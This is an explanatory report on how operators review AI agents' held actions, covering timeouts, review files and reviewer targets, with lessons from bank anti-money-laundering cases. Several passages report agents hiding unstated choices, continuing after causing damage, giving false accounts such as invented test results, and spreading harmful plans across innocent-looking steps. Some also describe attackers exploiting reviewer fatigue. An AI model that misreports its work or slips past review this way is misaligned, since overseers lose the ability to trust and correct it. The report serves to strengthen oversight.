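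A bank that holds a payment on suspicion of fraud must pay or refuse it by a deadline. UK banks normally have to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have had until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer and need time to investigate.

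Unlike in a laundering case, the bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and say what information would help. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer. Both requirements would suit an agent queue. The employee who asked for a payment should be told about the delay because they can often settle a doubt in a minute, and charging the cost of delays to the department that runs the queue would give its managers a reason to prevent them.

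### How Merrill Lynch's alerts expired after 13 months

In the system Merrill Lynch used, the default applied to alerts rather than payments. According to the SEC, if a group of related alerts had not scored high enough to become a case after 13 months, the alerts that were 13 months old "retired" without an investigation, and the newer ones formed a new group. The software did this automatically, so nobody had to decide that a particular alert was harmless.

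This could hide a slow pattern of suspicious transactions. Suppose each alert added 3 points and a customer triggered one every three months. At most five alerts would be under 13 months old at any time, giving 15 points, so the group would never reach the 20 it needed. The SEC does not describe how the points added up, so this is only an illustration. It does say that some of the uninvestigated activity involved subjects of earlier suspicious activity reports.

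In an agent queue, the closest equivalent to a retired alert is the notice about a medium-risk action that has already run. If unread notices disappear after 30 days, the operator may lose its last chance to find a mistake in time to correct it. The system should record each notice that expires unread and send a random sample of those records to a reviewer.

### What agent software does on timeout

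AWS recommends a timeout for every approval, followed by escalation or a safe fallback, which it says will typically be to block the action. How much of this the developer has to build depends on the AWS product:

- In Step Functions, which runs workflows, the developer can set a timeout on the approval step and send expired requests to a second reviewer, to a manager or to a fallback.
- In Bedrock Agents, the application that presents the request to the user has to handle the timeout itself.
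- AgentCore Runtime, which can keep a task open for hours, typically relies on the timeout in Step Functions.

AWS also describes how the wait can end by accident in AgentCore. If code waiting for a reviewer blocks the regular check that the agent is still working, the session ends after 15 minutes. The action then does not run, although nobody refused it, and the reviewer may later approve a request from an agent whose session has ended.

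If the developer sets no timeout, an approval step in Step Functions can wait until the workflow reaches its one-year limit. LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, had a similar default in late 2025. According to its documentation, a paused agent waited indefinitely for someone to resume it. So without a timeout, a held action usually keeps waiting. This is safer than releasing it, but the developer may never have considered it. Before an agent goes live, the operator should let a few test requests expire and see what happens.

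### Choosing a default for three agent actions

The operator can again compare the expected losses from releasing and refusing an action, and add the cost of having a second person review it. Suppose each of the following actions has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, the average for the example queue.

The first is a $60 refund, which the company pays as store credit and can cancel until the customer spends it. Releasing the refund would cost an average of $1.08, even if the company recovered nothing. Refusing it would probably bring a complaint that costs about $5 to handle. The refund can therefore run if nobody has reviewed it after four working hours. A reviewer can check it the next day, when the company may still be able to cancel it.

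This default needs a cap. Someone who knows that unreviewed refunds go through could flood the queue with 1,000 requests and collect $60,000. If the company limits unreviewed refunds to a total of $1,000 a day and one per customer each month, the other requests will stay in the queue and the unusual number will be obvious.

Next, the agent proposes to pay $40,000 to a new supplier. The company can't get the money back once it is sent, and the invoice is due in three working days, with a $200 fee for paying late. Releasing the payment unreviewed would cost an average of $720, and refusing it about $196. Calling a manager costs about $50 in working time. Even if the manager fails to answer one time in five and the payment is then refused, calling costs about $89 on average, assuming that managers who answer decide correctly.

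The reviewer could have one working day to decide, and the manager another. If neither decides, the system refuses the payment and tells the employee who asked for it, who still has a day to sort it out. Even where a late payment would cost $5,000, perhaps by stopping a production line, and releasing it would look cheaper than refusing it, escalation would cost only about $1,030 on the same assumptions, and much less with a second manager on call. The 1.8% is also only an average, and a fraudster can send the request on a holiday, when it is most likely to expire.

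Finally, the agent proposes to delete 200,000 old customer records. Deleting the wrong ones would cost $500,000, so releasing the action unreviewed would cost an average of $9,000. Keeping the records costs only $2 a day in storage, so there is no reason to call a manager. But the request shouldn't wait indefinitely, because some of those customers may place new orders in the meantime, and a reviewer who approved the old list three weeks later would delete active accounts. If nobody reviews the request within five working days, the system should refuse it, and the agent can then draw up a new list.

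| Action | Reviewer's time limit | If nobody decides | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 refund as store credit | 4 working hours | Release | Daily cap and a check the next day |
| $40,000 payment to a new supplier | 1 working day | Escalate for 1 working day, then refuse | Notice to the employee who asked |
| Deletion of 200,000 records | 5 working days | Refuse | New list before any new request |

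The company could make the deletion reversible by moving the records to a separate store for 30 days and erasing them afterwards. The move could then have a more lenient default, as the refund does. But if the erasure on day 30 is automatic, the records will still disappear without anyone reviewing the decision, so the erasure needs its own approval.

All these limits count working time, as the UK's seven days do. If the refund's four hours ran overnight, a request held at 6 p.m. would go through at 10 p.m. with no reviewer there to see it. The clock also has to stop on holidays and whenever the approval system is down. Otherwise a half-day outage would release every waiting refund up to the cap.

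## Giving reviewers what they need to decide

A time limit works only if the reviewer can reach a sound decision within it. A queue reviewer has to look up or guess whatever the request leaves out.

### What NatWest's investigators could not see

In *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, Mrs Justice Cockerill (2021) sentenced the British bank NatWest, the first bank criminally convicted under the UK's 2007 money laundering regulations. The case concerned one customer, the gold dealer Fowler Oldfield. When the company opened its account in 2011, NatWest expected it to have sales of £15 million a year and make no cash deposits. Over five years it deposited about £365 million, £264 million of it in cash.

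The large cash deposits began in November 2013. Between then and June 2016, staff and software flagged the account 21 times. Nineteen of the resulting investigations took place before a March 2016 review of the customer, and their records contain no assessment of whether the explanation for the switch to cash was believable.

The investigators did not have the customer's profile or risk rating, and did not ask for them. They also could not open the system where the relationship manager, the employee who looked after the customer, kept notes. In June 2014 the manager wrote there that the change in the business had "significant money laundering implications". Investigators asked for access in April 2015, but no document confirms that they got it.

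Access alone might not have been enough. The risk rating was wrong because it had dropped from high to low during a bulk update of customer records. The investigators also relied too heavily on explanations from the relationship manager, who had argued for accepting the customer. A reviewer therefore needs some facts that do not come from anyone who wants the transaction to go ahead, including the agent in an agent queue.

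### What belongs in the file

The FFIEC manual expects alert investigators to have the customer's profile, the account records and outside sources such as news searches. When examiners retest a bank's work, they pull the account-opening documents, two to three months of statements across the whole customer relationship, and copies of individual items such as cheques. They compare the activity with the customer's occupation or, for a business, with its type, size, location and market. Most of this has a counterpart for a held action:

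| What the reviewer needs to know | Bank alert | Held agent action |
|---|---|---|
| What should be happening | Customer's profile and expected activity | The task in the employee's own words, with any limits |
| What is happening | The transactions and who is on the other side | The exact action, with every value filled in, and its effects |
| Where it came from | Source of the money | What the agent read beforehand, and the source of each value |
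| What is connected to it | Past alerts and linked accounts | Earlier and waiting actions that involve the same task, recipient or data |
| What can still change | Whether the activity is continuing | Whether anyone can undo the action, and until when |

The first row is easy to get wrong. Deutsche Bank kept the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as a client until 2018, and a committee told staff to watch his accounts for unusual or suspicious transactions. A compliance officer took this to mean unusual compared with Epstein's own past transactions, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020). In 2017 the monitoring team received an alert about payments to a Russian model and a publicity agent, and one member replied that such activity was "normal for this client" and therefore not suspicious.

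The FFIEC manual warns that an account's history can mislead when the account behaves unlike others of its type. An agent's history can also mislead. If an agent has emailed customer lists to an outside address every week for months, one more email looks routine, even if nobody asked for the first one. The file should compare the action with the task first, then with the agent's past actions.

An agent may make assumptions where its task leaves gaps, or depart from its instructions, without telling anyone. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find such choices and point to the evidence for them. A reviewer told only that the agent "selected a supplier" cannot know that the employee had named a different one.

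### Prompts that show a command and not its effect

Many agents ask for approval with only a short prompt. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files on people's own computers. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described either demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet caused any known damage.

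User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched off approvals. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. At least six reports involved both problems. These counts can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. Faults in the harness (218 reports) and in the model's own choices (168) were more common causes than user review.

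Better prompts would not have directly helped in the 80 cases, because nobody was reading the prompts. But Zhong and colleagues argue that users switch approvals off because the prompts are so frequent and contain so little information.

Approval prompts typically show the command the agent wants to run, but it is often hard to tell from the command what it will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Conversely, one prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed a dense line of code that only replaced one word in one file. The user approved it and told Codex not to ask again about the same editing command, which can change other files too.

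Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, lets an agent work on files without touching the originals. It keeps every change separate until the user accepts it, and lists which files the agent modified, deleted or renamed. In a test of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed separate, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

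An operator can do something similar with a held deletion by running it on a copy of the database and showing the reviewer how many records it removes, with a sample of them. A payment or an email can't be tested this way, so the file has to describe the effect, such as who will receive the money and whether the bank can recall it.

A claim that an action can be undone also needs evidence. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The date of the last tested backup is more useful to a reviewer than the label "reversible".

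The same study gives a reason not to let the agent write the file. In reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. The agent's reasoning, which AWS recommends including, can help a reviewer understand what the agent was trying to do, but the amount, the recipient and the history should come directly from the company's systems.

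### One supplier payment, reviewed twice

Suppose the new supplier in the earlier example of a $40,000 payment is called Harlow Crates. A bare prompt shows the amount, the supplier's name and an account number ending in 4417, with buttons to approve or refuse. Nothing looks wrong, and a reviewer could approve the payment in half a minute.

The full file adds the following:

- A warehouse manager asked the agent to buy 2,000 crates from Harlow for at most $42,000.
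- The quote, the delivery record and the invoice all agree on $40,000.
- On Monday the agent set up Harlow as a supplier with an account ending in 2093, which it took from the signed quote.
- Yesterday the agent changed the account to the one ending in 4417, which it took from an email that arrived that morning.
- The company cannot recall the payment once it is sent. It is due in three working days, and paying late costs $200.

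The hold rule stopped neither Monday's step nor yesterday's. The table uses invented but plausible times, in minutes:

| Question | Bare prompt alone | Bare prompt, then searching | Full file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent want to do? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What did the employee ask for? | No answer | 4 | 0.5 |
| Do the quote, delivery and invoice match? | No answer | 8 | 1.5 |
| Where did the account number come from? | No answer | 6 | 1.5 |
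| What else has the agent done with this supplier? | No answer | 5 | 1 |
| Can the company recall it, and what would waiting cost? | No answer | 2 | 0.5 |
| Writing down the reason | Nothing to cite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 26 | 6 |

The reviewer with the full file sees two different account numbers and calls Harlow, using the phone number on the quote rather than the one in the email. Harlow confirms the account ending in 2093 and has never heard of the other, so the reviewer corrects the payment and releases it. The review takes eleven minutes, including five for the call, and saves $40,000.

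A diligent reviewer given only the prompt could reach the same answer in 26 minutes, plus the call, but would need access to every system involved. A team that can check 1,200 full files a day could check only about 277 prompts this way, so most reviewers would probably decide on the prompt alone.

There is stronger evidence that better information saves reviewers time than that it improves their judgement. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when the screen listed an agent's steps at length. With a redesigned screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects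 with no visible sign, and many had made only generic checks.

Trained reviewers who see the same kinds of payment every day may do better. It is hard to tell, because *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on human oversight uses artificial tasks. But an operator should not assume that a reviewer will notice that the two account numbers differ just because both are in the file. Software can compare them and put the mismatch at the top of the file. It should also mark any record it failed to retrieve, since NatWest's investigators closed alerts without asking for the records they lacked.

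### Reviewing related actions together

Neither of the agent's earlier steps with Harlow was alarming by itself, since setting up a supplier is ordinary work and suppliers do change banks. Structuring, or splitting up cash deposits, also relies on each step looking ordinary. Its legal definition covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). An analyst who looks at one deposit at a time has little chance of recognising it, so banks group alerts by customer and by linked account.

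NatWest investigated each alert on Fowler Oldfield without considering the earlier alerts as a whole. Closing alerts also made new ones less likely, because the software learned what to expect of the account. The bank now escalates accounts that staff repeatedly decide not to report. In the United States, Cote (2018) found in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine Securities Corporation* that a brokerage had repeatedly broken the rules, partly by failing to report groups of suspicious sales.

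An agent's harmful plan or bad mistake can also consist of steps that each look harmless. An agent might copy a customer list to a shared folder, open the folder to outsiders and send someone a link. If the rule holds all three steps and 20 reviewers each take whatever comes next, the chance that one person sees all three is about 1 in 400. If the rule holds only the last step, the reviewer sees a short email with a link in it. The file therefore has to include related actions that the rule did not hold.

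Grouping actions by task misses related steps spread over several tasks or agents. Grouping by recipient or by the data involved catches more of these. Grouping by agent alone is usually too broad, because a busy agent may take thousands of unrelated actions a day. A reasonable first version would show every action in the same task, plus every action in the past 90 days that involved the same recipient or sensitive data.

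A reviewer may still miss the pattern in a long chronological list of the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the earlier steps to the proposed one and shows their combined consequence. For the shared folder, it might read: "After this step, a person outside the company can open 12,000 customer records."

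A pattern is still only a reason to look harder. FinCEN told banks in the same 2025 guidance that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report; the bank must also have some reason to suspect evasion. Two payments of $6,000 to one supplier may be for two separate orders. Reviewers should also decide on each action in a group separately, or they could approve one bad payment along with nine good ones. If they refuse the last step of a harmful series, someone has to reverse the earlier steps. In the example, the folder would otherwise stay open to outsiders.

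### Written reasons and templates

Reviewers who must give a reason for a decision have to find one first, and the next person to review a related action can read it. Recorded reasons also help the operator improve the hold rule. If reviewers keep writing that a held payment was monthly rent under a signed lease, the operator can consider exempting such payments.

The FFIEC manual calls for "the specific reason for filing or not filing", and examiners check whether a sample of decisions is supported and reasonable. Many reasons would fail that test. In 2013, a background check at Deutsche Bank showed that a beneficiary of one of Epstein's trusts was an alleged co-conspirator. The bank cleared the alert by citing an email from five months earlier, in which an executive reported that two colleagues had seen no need for a special review of Epstein. That reason did not address the new information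 about the beneficiary.

Templates make empty reasons quicker to write. "Reviewed supporting documents, payment consistent with business purpose" would fit almost every payment in the queue, including the fraudulent one to Harlow. A useful reason would be false if pasted onto a different item, as "Harlow confirmed the account ending 2093 by phone, using the number on its quote" would be. Templates do save time and make records easier to search, so an operator could keep a menu for the type of decision and add one required field for the fact that settled it. The software should leave that field blank, because reviewers will probably accept any wording it suggests.

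US regulators have recently moved towards less documentation. In the October 2025 guidance, FinCEN and four banking regulators treat the record of a decision not to file a suspicious activity report as optional. They say a short statement will usually be enough, though more detail may make sense in complex cases. The FFIEC manual still contains its older wording, but a notice at the top refers examiners to the new guidance. A Treasury official had acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous" level of documentation, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

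The complaint is fair, because banks close far more alerts than they report, and long notes on harmless ones take time from the rest. The same applies to agents, where writing for half a minute on each of 1,018 held actions would take about eight and a half hours a day, more than one reviewer's entire working time. But an operator should be careful about copying the exemption, because deciding not to file a report corresponds to releasing an action, and wrong releases cause the damage. A choice from the menu is enough for a $60 refund, but a payment the company cannot recall warrants half a minute to write one specific sentence.

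## Setting targets for reviewers without making review perfunctory

Writing even one specific sentence takes time, and a reviewer who has to finish a set number of items a day will look for ways to save time. An operator needs to know how fast reviewers work to plan staffing, and the running example uses 60 reviews a day for this purpose. When a manager uses that figure to judge individual reviewers, it becomes a target and may change how they review.

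### What a daily target rewards

The 16 reviewers in the staffing example would keep up with newly held actions if each review took about 20 seconds less. Each reviewer would then do 64 reviews a day instead of 60, and a manager might reasonably set 64 as the target.

However, reviewers are unlikely to save the time evenly. Suppose a reviewer normally handles 56 ordinary items a day, at about 4 minutes 40 seconds each, and 4 doubtful ones that take 25 minutes each because the reviewer has to call a supplier or write up the problem for a manager. If the reviewer releases one doubtful item after only an ordinary look, that saves about 20 minutes, enough for four more ordinary reviews, and raises the day's total from 60 to 64 without hurrying any other item.

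If all 16 reviewers do this, 16 of the day's 64 doubtful items go through without a proper examination. If 12 of the day's 18 harmful actions are among the doubtful items, about 3 of those 12 get only a quick look. Meanwhile the backlog stops growing and waits stay short. Yield may fall because reviewers refuse fewer actions, and a manager could take that to mean the agents are behaving better.

The reviewer also takes less personal risk by releasing a doubtful item. Examining it will certainly put the reviewer behind that day, and refusing it may bring a complaint within the hour. Releasing it causes harm in about one case in five in this example, and that harm may surface months later or never. Bank analysts face a similar choice, since closing an alert takes less work than preparing a case.

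Average review time is a poor way to spot this behaviour. In the example it falls by only 6%, while the number of reviews lasting more than 20 minutes falls by a quarter, from 64 a day to 48. Long reviews can become rarer for good reasons, such as better files, so a manager who notices the change should re-examine some of the quick releases before blaming anyone.

Without any expectation about speed, one reviewer might do 30 items a day while colleagues do 60, and legitimate work would wait or expire. Measuring speed can also show that a workload has become impossible. A manager can use the figures to spot both problems without rewarding whoever closes the most items.

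### Alerts closed with template text

The best-documented example of perfunctory review is at Interactive Brokers, a large US online brokerage. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, fined the firm $15 million. According to FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2020), the firm encouraged analysts to insert boilerplate when they closed reviews, and a compliance manager considered the practice "efficient". The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

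One customer, who was running a Ponzi scheme, described himself as an "at home trader" who earned at most $250,000 a year and had a net worth of at most $5 million. He deposited more than $14 million and regularly lost over $100,000 a month. In one month he lost nearly $650,000 and deposited $900,000.

The firm's surveillance reports picked up his deposits, withdrawals and trades. Over three years, analysts used template language to close more than 460 reviews of those reports, or about three a week. One template said that the activity "does not appear unusual". Nobody at the firm asked him where the money came from. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2018 and received an eight-year prison sentence.

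The analysts had little time for each review. They carried out about 18,000 account reviews in 2010 and about 80,000 in 2016, but the firm added only two analysts between 2013 and 2016, for a total of six. If each worked 220 eight-hour days in 2016, each did about 61 account reviews a day, or one every eight minutes. They also had other work, including a monthly spreadsheet that took an analyst between five and ten days to read.

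In 2015 a compliance manager warned that the team was "chronically understaffed", and a year later reported having little time to check the staff's reviews. The firm's procedures required its AML compliance officer to look at one of each surveillance report every month, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines, suspends former Interactive Brokers AML Compliance Officer*. In a separate order against that officer, FINRA found that he had taken no steps to determine whether the firm's investigations were adequate. The analysts therefore had too many reviews, a fast way to close them, and little risk that anyone would notice a poor review.

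FINRA more directly linked workload to poor review at Morgan Stanley, which it fined $10 million in 2018 for this and other failures. It found that the firm devoted too few resources to reviewing alerts and that "consequently" its analysts often closed them without sufficiently investigating suspicious wire transfers, documenting their work, or both. The shortage lasted from 2011 to 2013, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morgan Stanley also settled without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA didn't separate poor investigation from poor documentation, so we can't tell how many of the closed alerts were reviewed properly but not documented.

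### Cutting review time at TD Bank

When TD Bank fell behind on reviewing alerts, its global head of anti-money laundering proposed less thorough review as part of the response. In 2018 the bank, the tenth-largest in the United States, had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and fewer than 60% of its alerts met its benchmarks for timely review, according to FinCEN's 2024 order. The following year, a senior executive called the lack of resources "really concerning". The anti-money laundering head responded, in part, with a plan to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor" and reduce the time analysts spent investigating.

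Reducing review time can be sensible if a bank first checks which steps never affect a decision. FinCEN criticizes TD Bank for cutting review time without reasonably addressing the underlying problem. But the order's account of the backlog does not show how much time the bank cut or how many decisions became worse. The bank finally cleared the backlog in 2020, which FinCEN attributes to more full-time staff, overtime and other process changes. TD Bank admitted the facts in its criminal plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

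TD Bank's managers tracked the backlog with a colour code, where red meant a significant backlog and green meant the team was keeping up. The code measured lateness, so a team could turn it green by hiring people or reading less. The bank also used contractors to reduce its backlog, and its own AML employees complained of "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work" that confused full-time staff. These complaints are opinions, unlike the failure rates measured in the audit of Coinbase's contractors.

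Senior managers had a cost target. At times, both the global head of AML and the US officer in charge of AML listed running the programme within a "flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. FinCEN considered this a disincentive to spend what compliance required. If an operator judges managers on cost and queue length, those managers may pass the pressure on to reviewers even without setting a daily target.

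### What former HSBC staff described

The clearest accounts of pressure to close many alerts come from HSBC's office in New Castle, Delaware. A US Senate investigation reported in July 2012 that the bank's US arm had at one point accumulated more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts. The same month, Reuters published interviews with people who had worked in New Castle on current alerts or on a look-back ordered by the OCC.

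In BankInfoBD's reprint of the Reuters investigation, *HSBC’s money-laundering crackdown riddled with lapses*, former compliance officer Everett Stern said the aim was to "close as many as you possibly can". A former contractor on the look-back described it as "just a factory", and another said supervisors "wanted quantity, not quality". One contractor said an investigator who could not find information about the other party to a transaction was told to close the case even if it looked suspect. HSBC replied that the quality of the work met its high expectations and that managers and quality-assurance teams reviewed it regularly.

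Stern later gave US authorities internal emails. In one, a manager praised the Delaware staff for clearing many alerts and listed the employees who had closed the most in the past week, according to American Banker's *HSBC Whistle-Blower Presses for New Laundering Probe*. The email is stronger evidence than a recollection because it shows that at least one manager publicly rewarded volume. But it does not show that staff had a quota, or how well the listed employees had examined their alerts.

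The two articles are also not fully independent, since Stern is a main source for both. He accused the bank of retaliating against him and left under a settlement. Other former employees have made similar complaints about time. ICIJ, a consortium of journalists, interviewed more than a dozen former HSBC compliance officers for *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*. They said that the bank did not give them enough time to investigate suspicious transactions meaningfully, even during the five years of outside monitoring that followed its 2012 settlement. HSBC pointed to its larger compliance staff and the more than $1 billion it had spent on compliance since 2015.

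None of this evidence proves that a quota caused poor review. Regulators blamed understaffing at Interactive Brokers, Morgan Stanley and TD Bank. More recently, New York, in its 2025 order against Block, and the OCC, in its 2026 findings on American Express, blamed poor planning or too few qualified staff. An individual quota would probably add to such pressure, but these cases don't document its effect.

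### How approval changed among 400 reviewers of agents' code

People may become less careful even without a target. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed people who reviewed AI agents' *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a project's code, on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software. Like a held action, a pull request has no effect on the project until someone accepts it.

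The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during a seven-month period in 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and pooled everyone's first tenth, second tenth and so on for comparison. They also compared the early and late parts of each person's reviews.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
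|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late part |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late part |

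The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of reviews, while the number of comments fell by 22%. The rise between the early and late parts was smaller, at 6.7 points, because each part averages over many reviews. In most reviews in the first tenth, the reviewer only commented, without approving the change or formally requesting changes. Much of the rise in approvals therefore came from a fall in these comment-only reviews.

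Between the early and late parts, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The increase was clearest for one agent, GitHub's Copilot, where approval rose by 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the estimates ranged from a rise of 3.8 points to a fall of 1.4, and all three were consistent with no change.

Yu and colleagues also examined 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. Of those reviewers, 728 had also reviewed agents' code. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, approval of people's code should have risen too.

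This control does not rule out that the agents improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and better agents would also raise approval for agents' code but not for people's. The study has no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers might also have learned which tasks agents do well and given them work that suited them better.

Yu and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation. The first is that approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date, whereas updates to the agents should affect everyone at about the same time. But a person's review count rises with the date, and half the people in the study had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two are hard to separate.

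The other argument is that reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Yu and colleagues interpret this as reduced effort, since reviewers with justified trust should still inspect the code as closely. However, the number of comments also depends on how many faults reviewers find, so careful reviewers would comment less if the code improved. The fall in comments therefore only suggests reduced effort, and the study is better evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed than that their judgement got worse.

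The delay runs from submission to review, so it includes time when nobody was looking at the code, and a longer delay does not mean that reviewers spent more time reading. Yu and colleagues think a growing workload is a likely cause of the longer delay. Because a slow queue can make hasty reviews look careful, an operator should record the wait and the active review separately, for instance by logging when a reviewer opens the file and which records they look at.

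The same uncertainty will arise in an agent queue. If a reviewer refuses 2% of held actions in January and 1% in June, the agents may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped examining the actions. The refusal rate alone cannot show which happened, but seeded items can help.

### Why reviewers miss rare harms

Laboratory experiments offer a more controlled test of what happens when most items are harmless. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of objects on a cluttered background, and varied how often a tool appeared. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

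In the running example, 1.8% of held actions are harmful, which is close to the lowest rate tested in the experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of the 18 harmful actions held each day, five or six would run. If they missed 7%, about one would. These figures only illustrate the possible size of the effect, because checking an invoice for six minutes is very different from searching a picture for a few seconds.

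Some of the misses may be hasty responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people often realised straight away that they had pressed the wrong key. When people could correct their last answer, missed rare targets were no longer a serious problem. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more complicated images, similar to luggage X-rays, still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Agent operators can easily offer a similar option by waiting a minute before running a released action, so that the reviewer can reverse the decision. The delay would help with slips, but not with harms the reviewer never noticed.

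Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's regular screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The later session was an obvious test, which may also have made them more careful.

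Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that rarity mostly makes people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Several attempts to change this failed, but a short period of retraining with common targets and immediate feedback on each answer worked. People continued to miss fewer targets for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

These experiments give another reason to improve the hold rule. The tenfold cut in false flags described earlier would raise the share of harmful actions in the queue from 1.8% to 15%. Reviewers would have fewer actions to review and, if they respond as the volunteers did, would miss a smaller share of the harmful ones.

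An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's declining attention. Turan simulated an attacker hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. The simulation used the same assumed fatigue curve as his work on thresholds, with a reviewer who can handle 25 items before tiring. When the hold rule stopped 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless requests gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it stopped only 26%, the attacker needed more than about 100 requests to have any chance. He calls for a study to measure how real reviewers tire. A daily target might make such an attack easier by giving a reviewer who has fallen behind another reason to approve a run of familiar requests quickly.

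### Choosing targets and other remedies

Most of the obvious remedies have little direct evidence behind them:

| Remedy | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Team target for queue age, with individual accuracy checks | No test in the studies and cases above | Reviewers rush old items if nobody checks accuracy |
| Minimum evidence for each decision | No test in the studies and cases above | Reviewers open records without reading them |
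| Rotating reviewers | Yu and colleagues suggest it but did not test it | New reviewers lack experience |
| Second look at long runs of approvals | Yu and colleagues suggest it but did not test it | Careful reviewers also produce long runs |
| Equal credit for escalating | No test in the studies and cases above | Reviewers escalate too much |
| Short retraining with many harmful items | Worked in visual-search experiments | May not carry over to payments and deletions |

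An operator could begin by making the team's manager responsible for the age of the queue and each reviewer responsible only for the accuracy of their own decisions. If the oldest action has waited more than half a working day, the manager has to find more reviewers or slow the agents. The accuracy measure has to count wrong refusals as well as wrong releases, or reviewers would be safest refusing everything. Enough of each reviewer's decisions also have to be checked, since each reviewer in the example sees only about one harmful action a day.

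If managers still want a daily count, they can weight it by the work involved. In the earlier example, a doubtful item takes about five times as long as an ordinary one, so a full examination could earn five points and an ordinary review one. A reviewer who fully examines all four doubtful items and reviews 56 ordinary ones earns 76 points, and would earn the same by giving one doubtful item only an ordinary review to fit in four more ordinary items. The extra credit should depend on evidence of the work, such as a call to the supplier, and a reviewer should earn it whether the decision is to release, refuse or escalate.

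More escalation also creates work for someone else. When TD Bank's investigators began to clear their backlog, requests to close customers' accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019, and until about that summer one person handled all such requests for retail accounts. Customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion into their accounts between 2018 and 2021. If reviewers in the example escalated half of their 64 doubtful items and a manager spent 10 minutes on each, managers would spend more than five hours a day on escalations.

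A minimum-evidence rule makes it harder to close an item at a glance. For a payment to a new supplier, the approval software could require the reviewer to open the record where the agent found the account number and enter how the supplier confirmed it. Interactive Brokers' templates show why a free-text box is not enough. If analysts had needed to enter the trader's stated income next to his deposits, they would have had to explain how someone with an income of at most $250,000 a year could deposit $900,000 in a month. As with written reasons, the rule should apply mainly to actions that could do serious damage.

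Rotation is harder to design from the available evidence. Half the people in the code-review study had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is less than two hours' work for a reviewer in the example. If scrutiny declines with the number of reviews, rotating reviewers every few months would be far too infrequent. If it declines because reviewers come to trust a particular agent, shorter shifts would not help, but switching reviewers between agents might. An operator could try different schedules with similar teams and compare their accuracy on the same seeded items.

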